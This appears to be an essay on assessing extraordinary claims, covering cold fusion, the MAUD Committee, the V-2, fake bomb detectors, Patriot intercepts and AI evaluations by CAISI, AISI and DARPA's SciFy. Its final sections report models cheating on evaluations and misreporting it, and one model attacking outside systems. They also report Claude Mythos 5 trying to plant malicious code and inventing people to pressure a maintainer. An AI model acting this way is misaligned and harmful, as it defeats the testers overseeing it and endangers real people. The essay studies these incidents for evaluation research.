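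Some proponents suggested that the energy went straight into vibrations of the metal, so that no radiation escaped. The panel answered that this would not explain the missing helium and tritium. Any such explanation also adds a second unknown process to the first, and both being real is less probable than either one alone. The revised claim therefore starts with a lower prior, although it avoids the very unfavourable likelihood ratio that the missing radiation would otherwise produce.

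The panel concluded that the evidence for cold fusion as a new nuclear process was "not persuasive", but did not say that anyone had disproved it. Even the strongest proponents said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could discount any experiment that failed to find it. The panel opposed special funding and new research centres, but was sympathetic to "modest support" for careful, cooperative experiments within existing budgets. It wanted experimenters to use closed cells, exchange materials, and look for heat and fusion products in the same cell at the same time.

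Cheap energy would have been so valuable that even people who doubted the claim could justify a few inexpensive experiments. A research centre would have cost much more, and the panel estimated that American laboratories had already spent several tens of millions of dollars investigating the claim. The department's acting director of energy research, James Decker (1990), accepted the report and its recommendations the following March.

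In late 2003 a group of scientists asked the Department of Energy to look again at the evidence for low energy nuclear reactions. The department sent their summary of the evidence to nine reviewers and invited nine more to a day of presentations. Its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records an approximately even split on whether the cells produced excess power. On whether nuclear reactions had occurred, two-thirds of the reviewers who commented did not find the evidence conclusive, one was convinced, and the others were "somewhat convinced". The proponents said they could reproduce the heat at will under the right conditions, but most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, said the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade of work. Helium was detected in 5 of the 16 cells that reportedly produced heat, at levels close to those in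 the surrounding air. No reviewer recommended a dedicated programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals.

The even split is less encouraging for cold fusion than it sounds. A real effect should become clearer as instruments improve, and calorimeters had improved greatly since 1989. Yet after fifteen years the effect was no larger or more reliable, as one would expect if the heat came from small measurement errors. This does not prove that measurement error was the cause, and half the reviewers were prepared to say that something unexplained was happening.

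The proponents complained mainly that the 1989 panel had let theory overrule experiment. Greco notes that the panel based its conclusions on what was known about hot fusion, though a new process need not work the same way. New Energy Times' *1989 DOE Cold Fusion Review Archive*, on a website sympathetic to the field, accuses one panel member, the physicist Richard Garwin, of dismissing tritium measurements because theory said there should have been neutrons too. The complaint is partly fair, because the missing neutrons are good evidence that the tritium did not come from ordinary fusion, but they do not show that there was no tritium. The panel mostly respected this distinction in its published conclusions, where it ruled out only the known reaction and called for further checks on the tritium.

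Proponents were happier with how the department treated them in 2004. In Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005), the electrochemist Michael McKubre welcomed being "treated like normal scientists", and the theorist Peter Hagelstein said the reviewers had opened a door. Decker, by then a senior official in the department's Office of Science, replied that it had always considered individual proposals.

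### The MAUD Committee

An atomic bomb must have sounded at least as extraordinary as cold fusion. In 1939 Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. Physicists then thought that a chain reaction would take tons of uranium, far more than an aircraft could carry. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that it would take less than a kilogram of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily.

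This removed the reason for Tizard's odds rather than outweighing them. The government set up a scientific panel, the MAUD Committee, under the physicist George Thomson, who had recently failed to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium and had decided that it was not worth pursuing. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief". By the summer of 1941 it had concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT.

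It based this conclusion on calculation and on experiments with the parts of the problem it could test. It had no demonstration, and admitted that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale", because less than the critical amount of uranium-235 will not explode. A neutron that splits one nucleus releases others, and the reaction grows if enough of these hit further nuclei before they escape. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so a large enough lump must explode. The size needed depends mainly on how easily neutrons hit and split the nuclei, which physicists can measure with tiny samples. Other experiments tested ways of separating the two forms of uranium.

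The estimate was very sensitive to those measurements. If the nuclei are half as easy to hit, the critical radius doubles and the critical mass goes up eightfold. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) would say only that the mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms. But the conclusion that a bomb was feasible was much less sensitive. A bomber could carry even 100 kilograms of uranium, and the plant the MAUD Committee had in mind, which would make a kilogram a day, would produce that much in about three months instead of the roughly eleven days needed for the committee's own estimate. The MAUD Committee was right to check whether its figure could be wrong by enough to matter, which it judged "most unlikely".

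The bomb's consequences were extraordinary, but it relied on accepted physics, whereas cold fusion could work only if accepted theory was wrong. The committee was less reliable on practical matters. It expected enough material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, but the first one did not explode until July 1945.

The case for acting did not depend on certainty. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) had argued that if Germany might get such a weapon, the most effective reply would be to threaten it with a similar one, so production should start as soon as possible. That risk makes *M* enormous. The committee also kept *F* down at first. It recommended the highest priority but noted that very large spending would not be necessary until a 20-stage model of the separation plant had passed its tests. *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, recounts that Vannevar Bush, who directed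 US war research, received a draft of the committee's report only days after a disappointing report from the Academy.

### The V-2 rocket

Two years later, Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), a distinguished physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, made the opposite mistake. By the spring of 1943 British intelligence had many reports that Germany was building a long-range rocket, and Cherwell didn't believe them.

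R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry and a former student of Cherwell's, thought the rocket was real. An anonymous letter that reached the British in Oslo in 1939 had named Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, as a weapons test site. Agents and foreign workers had reported rockets there. In March 1943 hidden microphones recorded two captured German generals discussing a rocket project. In June Jones found what looked like a rocket in an aerial photograph of Peenemünde.

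Cherwell told ministers on 29 June that the objects were probably a hoax to draw attention from some other weapon, perhaps a pilotless aircraft. Jones replied that a hoax there would invite the British to bomb one of Germany's most important research stations. A deceiver can feed the same story to agents and cameras, so these sources are not fully independent. It is much harder to plant a story in a private conversation between prisoners, and the generals did not know anyone was listening, so the recording was also hard to reconcile with a hoax.

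Cherwell's low prior came from an engineering argument. British rockets burned cordite, a solid explosive, and Britain's leading rocket experts assumed that a German rocket would too. A solid-fuel rocket burns its charge inside its casing, so the whole casing has to be strong enough to withstand the pressure, which makes it heavy. A solid-fuel rocket able to reach London from the Continent would weigh 60 tons or more. Cherwell thought a rocket that heavy was impractical, and he was probably right.

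The V-2 held alcohol and liquid oxygen in light tanks and pumped them into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber had to withstand high pressure. The effect on range follows from the rocket equation, *v* = *u* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁), where *v* is the final speed, *u* the exhaust speed, *m*₀ the launch mass and *m*₁ the mass once the propellant has gone. About 70 per cent of the V-2's 12.5 tonnes was propellant. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres a second, this gives a final speed of about 2.4 kilometres a second before losses to gravity and air resistance. If a heavy casing had limited the propellant to half the launch mass, the final speed would have been about 1.4 kilometres a second. Range increases roughly with the square of speed, so the lighter construction gives about three times the range.

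Cherwell's calculation was sound, but his conclusion could be no more certain than his assumption about the fuel. Robert Goddard had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in the United States in 1926, and German enthusiasts had flown several in the early 1930s. If Cherwell had allowed a 20 per cent chance of liquid fuel and an even chance that such a rocket would work, his prior would have been 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent pieces of evidence, each only three times as likely if the rocket was real as if it was not, would then have raised that probability to 75 per cent.

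People who believed in the rocket also assumed it was a huge solid-fuel machine, so they feared warheads of up to ten tons. The V-2 carried a one-ton warhead. In the autumn Isaac Lubbock, an engineer who had built a British liquid-fuelled rocket, explained how the Germans could have built theirs, but Cherwell remained doubtful.

Ministers acted before the experts agreed, and Britain sent 596 bombers to Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943. Britain lost 40 bombers and 245 airmen, and the raid killed at least 500 slave workers, so *F* was considerable. The first V-2 hit London in September 1944.

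### What prior suits an AI claim

Someone judging a claim about AI also needs a prior, and can base it on how similar claims have turned out. For example, if 14 of a developer's last 20 comparable claims held up in independent testing, about 70 per cent is a reasonable prior for the next one. The difficulty is deciding which claims are comparable.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected, and the results suggest that many people's priors have been too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

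Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September. Todd blames part of the error on assuming that the faster progress after 2024 might well fade.

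This is limited evidence, because Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. Benchmarks also tend to improve together, so several missed forecasts may amount to one mistake about the general trend. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a very different picture, in which only one of five settled predictions had come true by August. But it is a tiny, unsigned tally of the most attention-grabbing public predictions, such as that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both results could be right, since a group's median forecast can be too cautious even when its boldest members are wrong.

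The kind of claim seems to matter more than the general mood about AI. Most of the underestimates that Todd found concern performance, chiefly scores on difficult tests, though revenue also beat most forecasts. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. So an announcement that a new model has beaten its predecessor on a hard benchmark is no longer extraordinary, and an assessor who demands extraordinary evidence for it is likely to miss real capabilities. A claim that the same model will transform an industry within a year still deserves a much lower prior. (Predicting when a capability will arrive is also a separate problem from judging whether a particular model already has it.)

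### SciFy

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to automate part of this judgement. Its *SciFy* programme, short for Scientific Feasibility, is a 32-month effort to build AI tools that assess whether a claimed capability is possible. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives a typical example, a 2022 claim by Chinese researchers that fairly basic quantum computers could in theory break widely used encryption. Some experts doubted the claim, but the possibility was alarming.

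The tools split a claim into parts and check each one separately. If a rival announces self-repairing armour, for example, a tool might find from the scientific literature that the material would be liquid on a hot day in the tropics. One system, FARSCAPE, gives the parts to as many as 16 AI agents, and a main agent then checks their evidence and reconciles their findings. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026) describes how FARSCAPE produces a feasibility score, along with its reasoning, sources and unresolved questions, for a human analyst to inspect.

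DARPA planned three trials, on materials science, AI and quantum computing. In the first, the teams had 48 hours to assess about 200 claims, and every team met DARPA's goal of "moderate" agreement with human experts. Clayton Kerce, who leads FARSCAPE, recalled that experts changed their own assessments 19 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's analysis. That figure is only a recollection, and it is hard to interpret because the experts may have been correcting mistakes, or they may have abandoned correct answers because the AI's argument was fluent.

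The test set from that trial is now public. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) describes 197 claims that materials scientists wrote and rated from −2 (95 per cent confident that the claim is infeasible) to +2 (95 per cent confident that it is feasible). It measures agreement between raters with weighted kappa, in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of experts scored 0.56 at first. This rose to 0.74 after the scientists who wrote the disputed claims clarified the wording and, in some cases, changed their own ratings. Three OpenAI models without web access, the newest being GPT-5, agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with each other, though newer models did better. All three are well behind the leading models of December 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

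A more lasting limitation is that the correct answers are expert opinions, not experimental results. A tool that had agreed perfectly with Britain's rocket experts in June 1943 would have dismissed the V-2. One of the test claims concerns a superconducting alloy that contains a lot of iron, cobalt and nickel. The expert rated it −2 because magnetism disrupts "conventional" superconductivity. This is probably right, but like Cherwell's argument it assumes the usual mechanism. The experts also found it hard to write claims that were new, difficult and feasible, because such claims usually seemed obvious or needed an experiment before anyone could agree. The test therefore probably contains few surprising claims that are true, the kind a government would most regret missing.

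*Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026), a study partly funded by SciFy, warns that language models can give confident explanations with little basis when their evidence is incomplete, and does not recommend using them to accept or reject claims automatically. DARPA has nevertheless asked the Georgia Tech team to help build Tech Council in a Box, a related tool for helping its staff screen research proposals. The five-point scale would be a problem if officials used it for decisions like the ones in this section, because even the lowest rating, taken literally, leaves a 5 per cent chance that the claim is feasible. If a miss would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, that is more than twice the probability at which a government should act.

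## The difference between a demonstration and a controlled test

An expert's rating of a claim is no more reliable than the expert, so assessors should normally test the claim if they can. But a test is useful only if a false claim would probably fail it. In a *demonstration*, the claimant chooses the conditions and shows the capability working. In a *controlled test*, someone else designs the trial so that a false claim should fail. Suppose 95 per cent of working devices and 80 per cent of useless ones succeed in demonstrations, because sellers rehearse. A success then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is very weak evidence that the device works. If 95 per cent of working devices but only 1 per cent of useless ones would pass a controlled test, the ratio for a pass is 95.

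A test is controlled to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The assessor, not the claimant, sets the conditions.
2. Nobody present can leak the right answer.
3. The assessor defines success before the trial starts.
4. The assessor knows how often someone would succeed by chance.

### Fake bomb detectors

In the mid-1990s a South Carolina company sold American police forces and schools the Quadro Tracker, a plastic box with an antenna that swung freely on a hinge. The antenna was supposed to turn towards drugs, guns or explosives once the user inserted the matching card. FBI specialists found nothing inside that could detect anything, and a federal court banned sales of the device in 1996. James McCormick, a former British police officer, later sold Iraq thousands of a similar device, the ADE 651. Gary Bolton, a British businessman, sold another, the GT200, to buyers including the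 Thai army. English courts jailed both men for fraud in 2013.

Many users sincerely believed in these devices. In 2009 Rod Nordland, a *New York Times* reporter, interviewed Jehad al-Jabiri, the Iraqi general in charge of the interior ministry's bomb squads. Jabiri put a grenade and a machine pistol in plain view in his office and invited Nordland to find them with an ADE 651. The device failed twice for Nordland but worked every time for a policeman, and Jabiri told Nordland that he needed more training. (An Iraqi court later jailed Jabiri for corruption over the purchases.)

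The policeman could see the weapons, but he may not have been cheating. The antenna swings if the holder's hand tilts even too slightly for the holder to notice, and people tend to tilt it toward where they expect it to point. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect, and it also moves dowsing rods. Hiding the weapons from the operator isn't quite enough to prevent it, because the operator can pick up cues from anyone who knows where they are. In a double-blind trial, neither the operator nor anyone the operator meets knows where the weapons are.

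Thailand ran such a trial in February 2010, a few months after two bombs went off in vehicles that soldiers had checked with the GT200. In each of 20 rounds, officials hid a small amount of the explosive C-4 in one of four boxes, and operators used the GT200 to choose a box. Someone guessing would be right five times on average, and the operators were right four times.

A guesser would score four or fewer out of 20 about 41 per cent of the time, so the result is unremarkable for a useless device. A device that found the right box 80 per cent of the time would score that low less than once in ten million trials. Twenty rounds are also enough to set a good pass mark. If an assessor requires 11 correct choices, a guesser passes about once in 250 trials and the 80 per cent device passes more than 99 per cent of the time. The trial could not exclude a tiny effect, though nobody had bought the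 GT200 for one. A device that was right 30 per cent of the time would score four or fewer in nearly a quarter of trials.

Defining success before a test removes most excuses for failure. When an ADE 651 pointed at a harmless car, users could blame the driver's perfume, and when it missed a weapon, they could blame a nervous operator. With enough such explanations, no result counts against the device. Testers can prevent this by asking the operators before each session whether the device is working and the conditions suit it, and then counting every choice the operators make.

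Soldiers at a checkpoint see a very uneven sample of the device's results. A soldier's suspicion of a nervous driver may be enough to move the antenna, and a search sometimes finds a weapon, which the unit remembers as a success for the device. When the antenna doesn't move for a car carrying weapons, the car drives on and the soldiers usually never find out. Soldiers can therefore use a device that does nothing thousands of times and honestly grow more confident in it. Some Thai officers kept defending the GT200 even after the trial. Wrongly accepting such a device was very dangerous because guards who trusted it searched fewer cars by hand. In October 2009, bombers got about two tons of explosives into central Baghdad and killed 155 people.

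The Thai result was unsurprising given the product's history. In 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had run a double-blind trial of a closely related device, the MOLE, and found it no better than chance. A seller can escape a bad result by changing a product's name and casing, so a buyer should ask whether a new product differs in any important way from one that has already failed.

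### The Patriot missile and the meaning of "intercept"

Success in war is often much harder to establish than whether a box contains explosive, which anyone can check by opening it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American crews tried to stop them with Patriot missiles, originally designed to shoot down aircraft. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged. After the war, the Army claimed success rates of over 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and over 50 per cent in Israel. In April 1992 it lowered these to over 70 and over 40 per cent.

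Part of the fall came from questioning what counted as an intercept. Brigadier General Robert Drolet, who was responsible for the programme, told a congressional subcommittee that Bush's statement had been accurate. He said that Bush had not said "killed" or "destroyed", and that an intercept meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. Stricter definitions would require the Patriot to explode close enough to damage the Scud, to knock it off course, or to destroy its warhead. The right definition depends on the target. A Scud that lands two kilometres off course has probably missed an airfield, but in Tel Aviv it may hit a different street. Damaging only the Scud's empty fuel tank would not protect either place.

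The choice of denominator also mattered, because Bush counted only Scuds that Patriots had engaged. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, long enough for a small timing error in its software to grow to a third of a second. As a result, the battery looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky and never fired. Bush's method would not count this as a failure, because no Patriot had engaged the Scud.

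GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the Army's evidence in September 1992. The Army was highly confident that Patriots had destroyed or disabled the warhead in about 25 per cent of engagements. GAO found the strongest kind of evidence, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about 9 per cent. For most of the rest of the 25 per cent, radar data showed that a Patriot had come close to the Scud but not that it had done any damage. The 9 per cent figure is the share of engagements with good evidence of success, though people sometimes misquote it as the Patriot's success rate. GAO concluded that nobody had the data to work out the true rate. American commanders had decided against connecting data recorders to the batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

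Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the true success rate was much lower than the Army's estimate and possibly zero. He first compared the damage around Tel Aviv before and after the Patriots arrived. Thirteen undefended Scud attacks had damaged about 2,700 apartments, and 11 attacks that Patriots engaged damaged nearly 7,800. The increase suggests that the Patriots stopped few Scuds, but a single missile that lands in a crowded district can change such totals, and falling Patriots may have caused some of the damage.

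Postol and his colleague George Lewis then studied television footage of the engagements. They saw many Patriots explode well away from the Scuds, and Scuds that continued to the ground and exploded, but no clear case of a destroyed warhead. The Army and its supporters objected that news cameras were far too slow. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second and the missiles closed at perhaps 3 kilometres a second, so the distance between them shrank by about 100 metres between frames. This is good reason to distrust estimates of near misses, but it doesn't explain misses of several hundred metres or explosions on the ground. A group of physicists led by Jeremiah Sullivan later reviewed the technical objections and largely upheld the use of the footage. Postol probably had the stronger argument, but the footage did not cover every engagement, so it could not establish a success rate of zero.

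The Patriot had reportedly succeeded in all 17 of its tests before the war, but the targets in those tests flew predictably. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and they tended to break up and spiral as they came down. The war exposed the Patriot to realistic conditions that the controlled tests had lacked, but nobody had arranged to measure the results.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

State AI evaluators can decide what to measure before they run a model. CAISI did so when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation on 1 May and judged the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

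CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
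| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on three of these tests and was very slightly ahead on average over the other six. Because DeepSeek also chose its tests, it could have reported its scores honestly and still given a flattering picture. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing any results so that it could not choose tests to favor a particular outcome.

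Two of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst were *held-out tests*, whose questions have not been published. One was PortBench, built by CAISI, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are only "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. Held-out questions make it harder for a model to have learned the answers beforehand, roughly as the closed boxes kept the GT200 operators from seeing what was inside.

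These scores are only weak evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions. DeepSeek's score fell by 30 points between the public software test and the held-out one, but GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 32, so the held-out test may be harder for models of this strength. DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that test's hacking challenges come from a public platform.

CAISI also checked for the opposite kind of mistake, a low score caused by setting up the model badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This check is sensible but limited, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. Matching the score does not show that CAISI's software for longer tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, suited DeepSeek as well as it suited the American models.

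### From scores to an eight-month lag

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability *p* that the model completes the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The odds that a model completes a task, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of completing it. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

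CAISI scored models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of completing a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek completes 20 per cent of the time, its odds are 0.25 and GPT-5.5's are about 3.1, which is a probability of about 76 per cent. On an easy task that DeepSeek completes 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5's probability is about 99 per cent, a gain of only 9 percentage points. Tests that nearly every model passes therefore reveal little about which model is better.

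CAISI converted the gap in points into a lag in time by plotting the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and looking at how much earlier the American models had reached a given level. Each of the two scores above has a margin of error of 28 points, so the odds ratio could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 16. This margin accounts for chance variation on the tasks CAISI used, but not for the choice of tasks.

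That choice is the part of the evaluation most open to criticism. CAISI weighted the domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain. In the table, abstract reasoning and cyber have one test each, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. The three tests on which DeepSeek lagged carry half the weight. DeepSeek is 7.7 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 when scores are averaged by domain, but only 4.8 points behind in a plain average of the nine tests. Committing to a suite in advance prevents an evaluator from picking tests after seeing the results, but the suite may still not be a fair sample of what people want models to do.

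The formula also uses one number to describe a model's ability at everything. DeepSeek equalled GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition but solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges, so "eight months behind" understates the gap for some uses and overstates it for others. Because PortBench is kept secret, outsiders cannot inspect it.

These objections do not show that DeepSeek's own comparison was right. Equal weighting is a simple convention that CAISI did not adjust to get a particular answer, and a plain average would give a third of the weight to mathematics tests on which every model in the table scored nearly full marks. The critics have good reason to doubt that the lag is exactly eight months, but less reason to doubt that DeepSeek was further behind than its own figures implied. AISI put the recent open models it tested four to seven months behind on cyber tasks alone.

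CAISI used a similar method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding when it came out, but on PortBench it scored 41.7 per cent, well behind Opus 4.8's 60.7. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

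The two assessments' estimates of Chinese developers' lag, eight months and then six, are not directly comparable, so they do not establish that the lag shrank. The table of GLM-5.2's results has no abstract-reasoning test, which was one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, and it includes a new hacking benchmark. The scale had also changed slightly. In July 400 points meant a tenfold increase in the odds, which would turn the 76 per cent in the example above into 78. Small choices in testing can also have a large effect on scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, which is larger than most of the differences between models on those tests.

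### When the model itself cheats

A bomb detector cannot look inside the boxes used to test it, but an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, can sometimes find the answers to its test. The test designer therefore has to keep the answers hidden even when the model searches for them.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. In AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for the answer, or attacked systems outside the exercise. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent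 for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model.

These rates are minimums because AISI found the attempts with a second AI model that read the records of each run and could have missed some. The small differences between models may therefore reflect how easy their cheating was to spot. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable it is.

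The main risk of cheating in a test is that evaluators will accept a false capability claim. If a model can solve 40 per cent of the tasks and passes a tenth of the rest by cheating undetected, its score rises to 46 per cent. A model may also perform below its ability, which calls for different checks. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning helps, but they often cheated without mentioning it there.

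AISI staff check the test records by hand before they publish a capability result, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated a published score. AISI acknowledges that its staff would not know about a cheat that fooled both them and the monitor. CAISI has also had trouble with cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a tool that searches the records of CAISI's past tests for it. This checking takes time, and evaluators are already under pressure to finish before a model's release.

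A task with no legitimate solution could in principle be a useful control, because any model that appears to solve it must have cheated. AISI accidentally ran such a task, and one model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, setting off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

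### Realistic tests and safe tests

A more serious incident took place between 25 and 28 July, a few days after AISI published the cheating study. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of the runs, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

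In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, though in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, not any technical barrier.

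AISI had opened the connection itself, so the models had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI said it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Errors in some of the task instructions also made the exercise appear impossible without going outside it. These errors probably encouraged the behaviour, but they do not fully explain it, because in some runs the model acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

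One possible defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models and advised evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour merely because a model said it was in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the unauthorised actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so they were not a one-off.

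AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed their design. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that detection after an incident "will not be enough".

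The drawback of these changes is that a model may score lower without tools that a real attacker would have, so the evaluator may miss a dangerous capability. The pause also risked missing one, because for about two months AISI was not running the tests most likely to reveal a serious new hacking ability. Unrestricted internet access makes conditions more realistic, but it also makes the score harder to trust because the model can look up solutions.

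AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and is building controls that allow some connections and block others. This seems the right compromise, because a model that needs to download a standard hacking tool does not need to write to strangers. An evaluator could also copy the useful parts of the internet into the sealed network, then run the same tasks with and without them to see how much the access helps. Attacks that depend on deceiving people are harder to test this way. In the July runs, a real maintainer saw through an attempted deception, which is evidence that no simulated network could have produced, but nobody had asked the maintainer to take part. A safer test would need people who agree to be targets, and they would probably be more suspicious than the public.

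## What a failure to find a capability shows

A *null result* is a test in which the claimed capability did not appear. It puts an upper bound on the capability, which, if real, was too rare or too weak to show up in that many trials under those conditions. Sometimes the bound is low enough to settle a dispute. A null result does not prove that the capability does not exist, although assessors who never believed in it may be especially tempted to treat it as proof. The result is nearly worthless if the test could not have detected the capability, or if the thing under test behaved differently because it was being tested.

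### Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, the model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn each one into an attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

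If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails 41 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^41. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^41 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

Kimi K3 could therefore have a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. (Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer.) At that rate, an attacker who tried ten flaws would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

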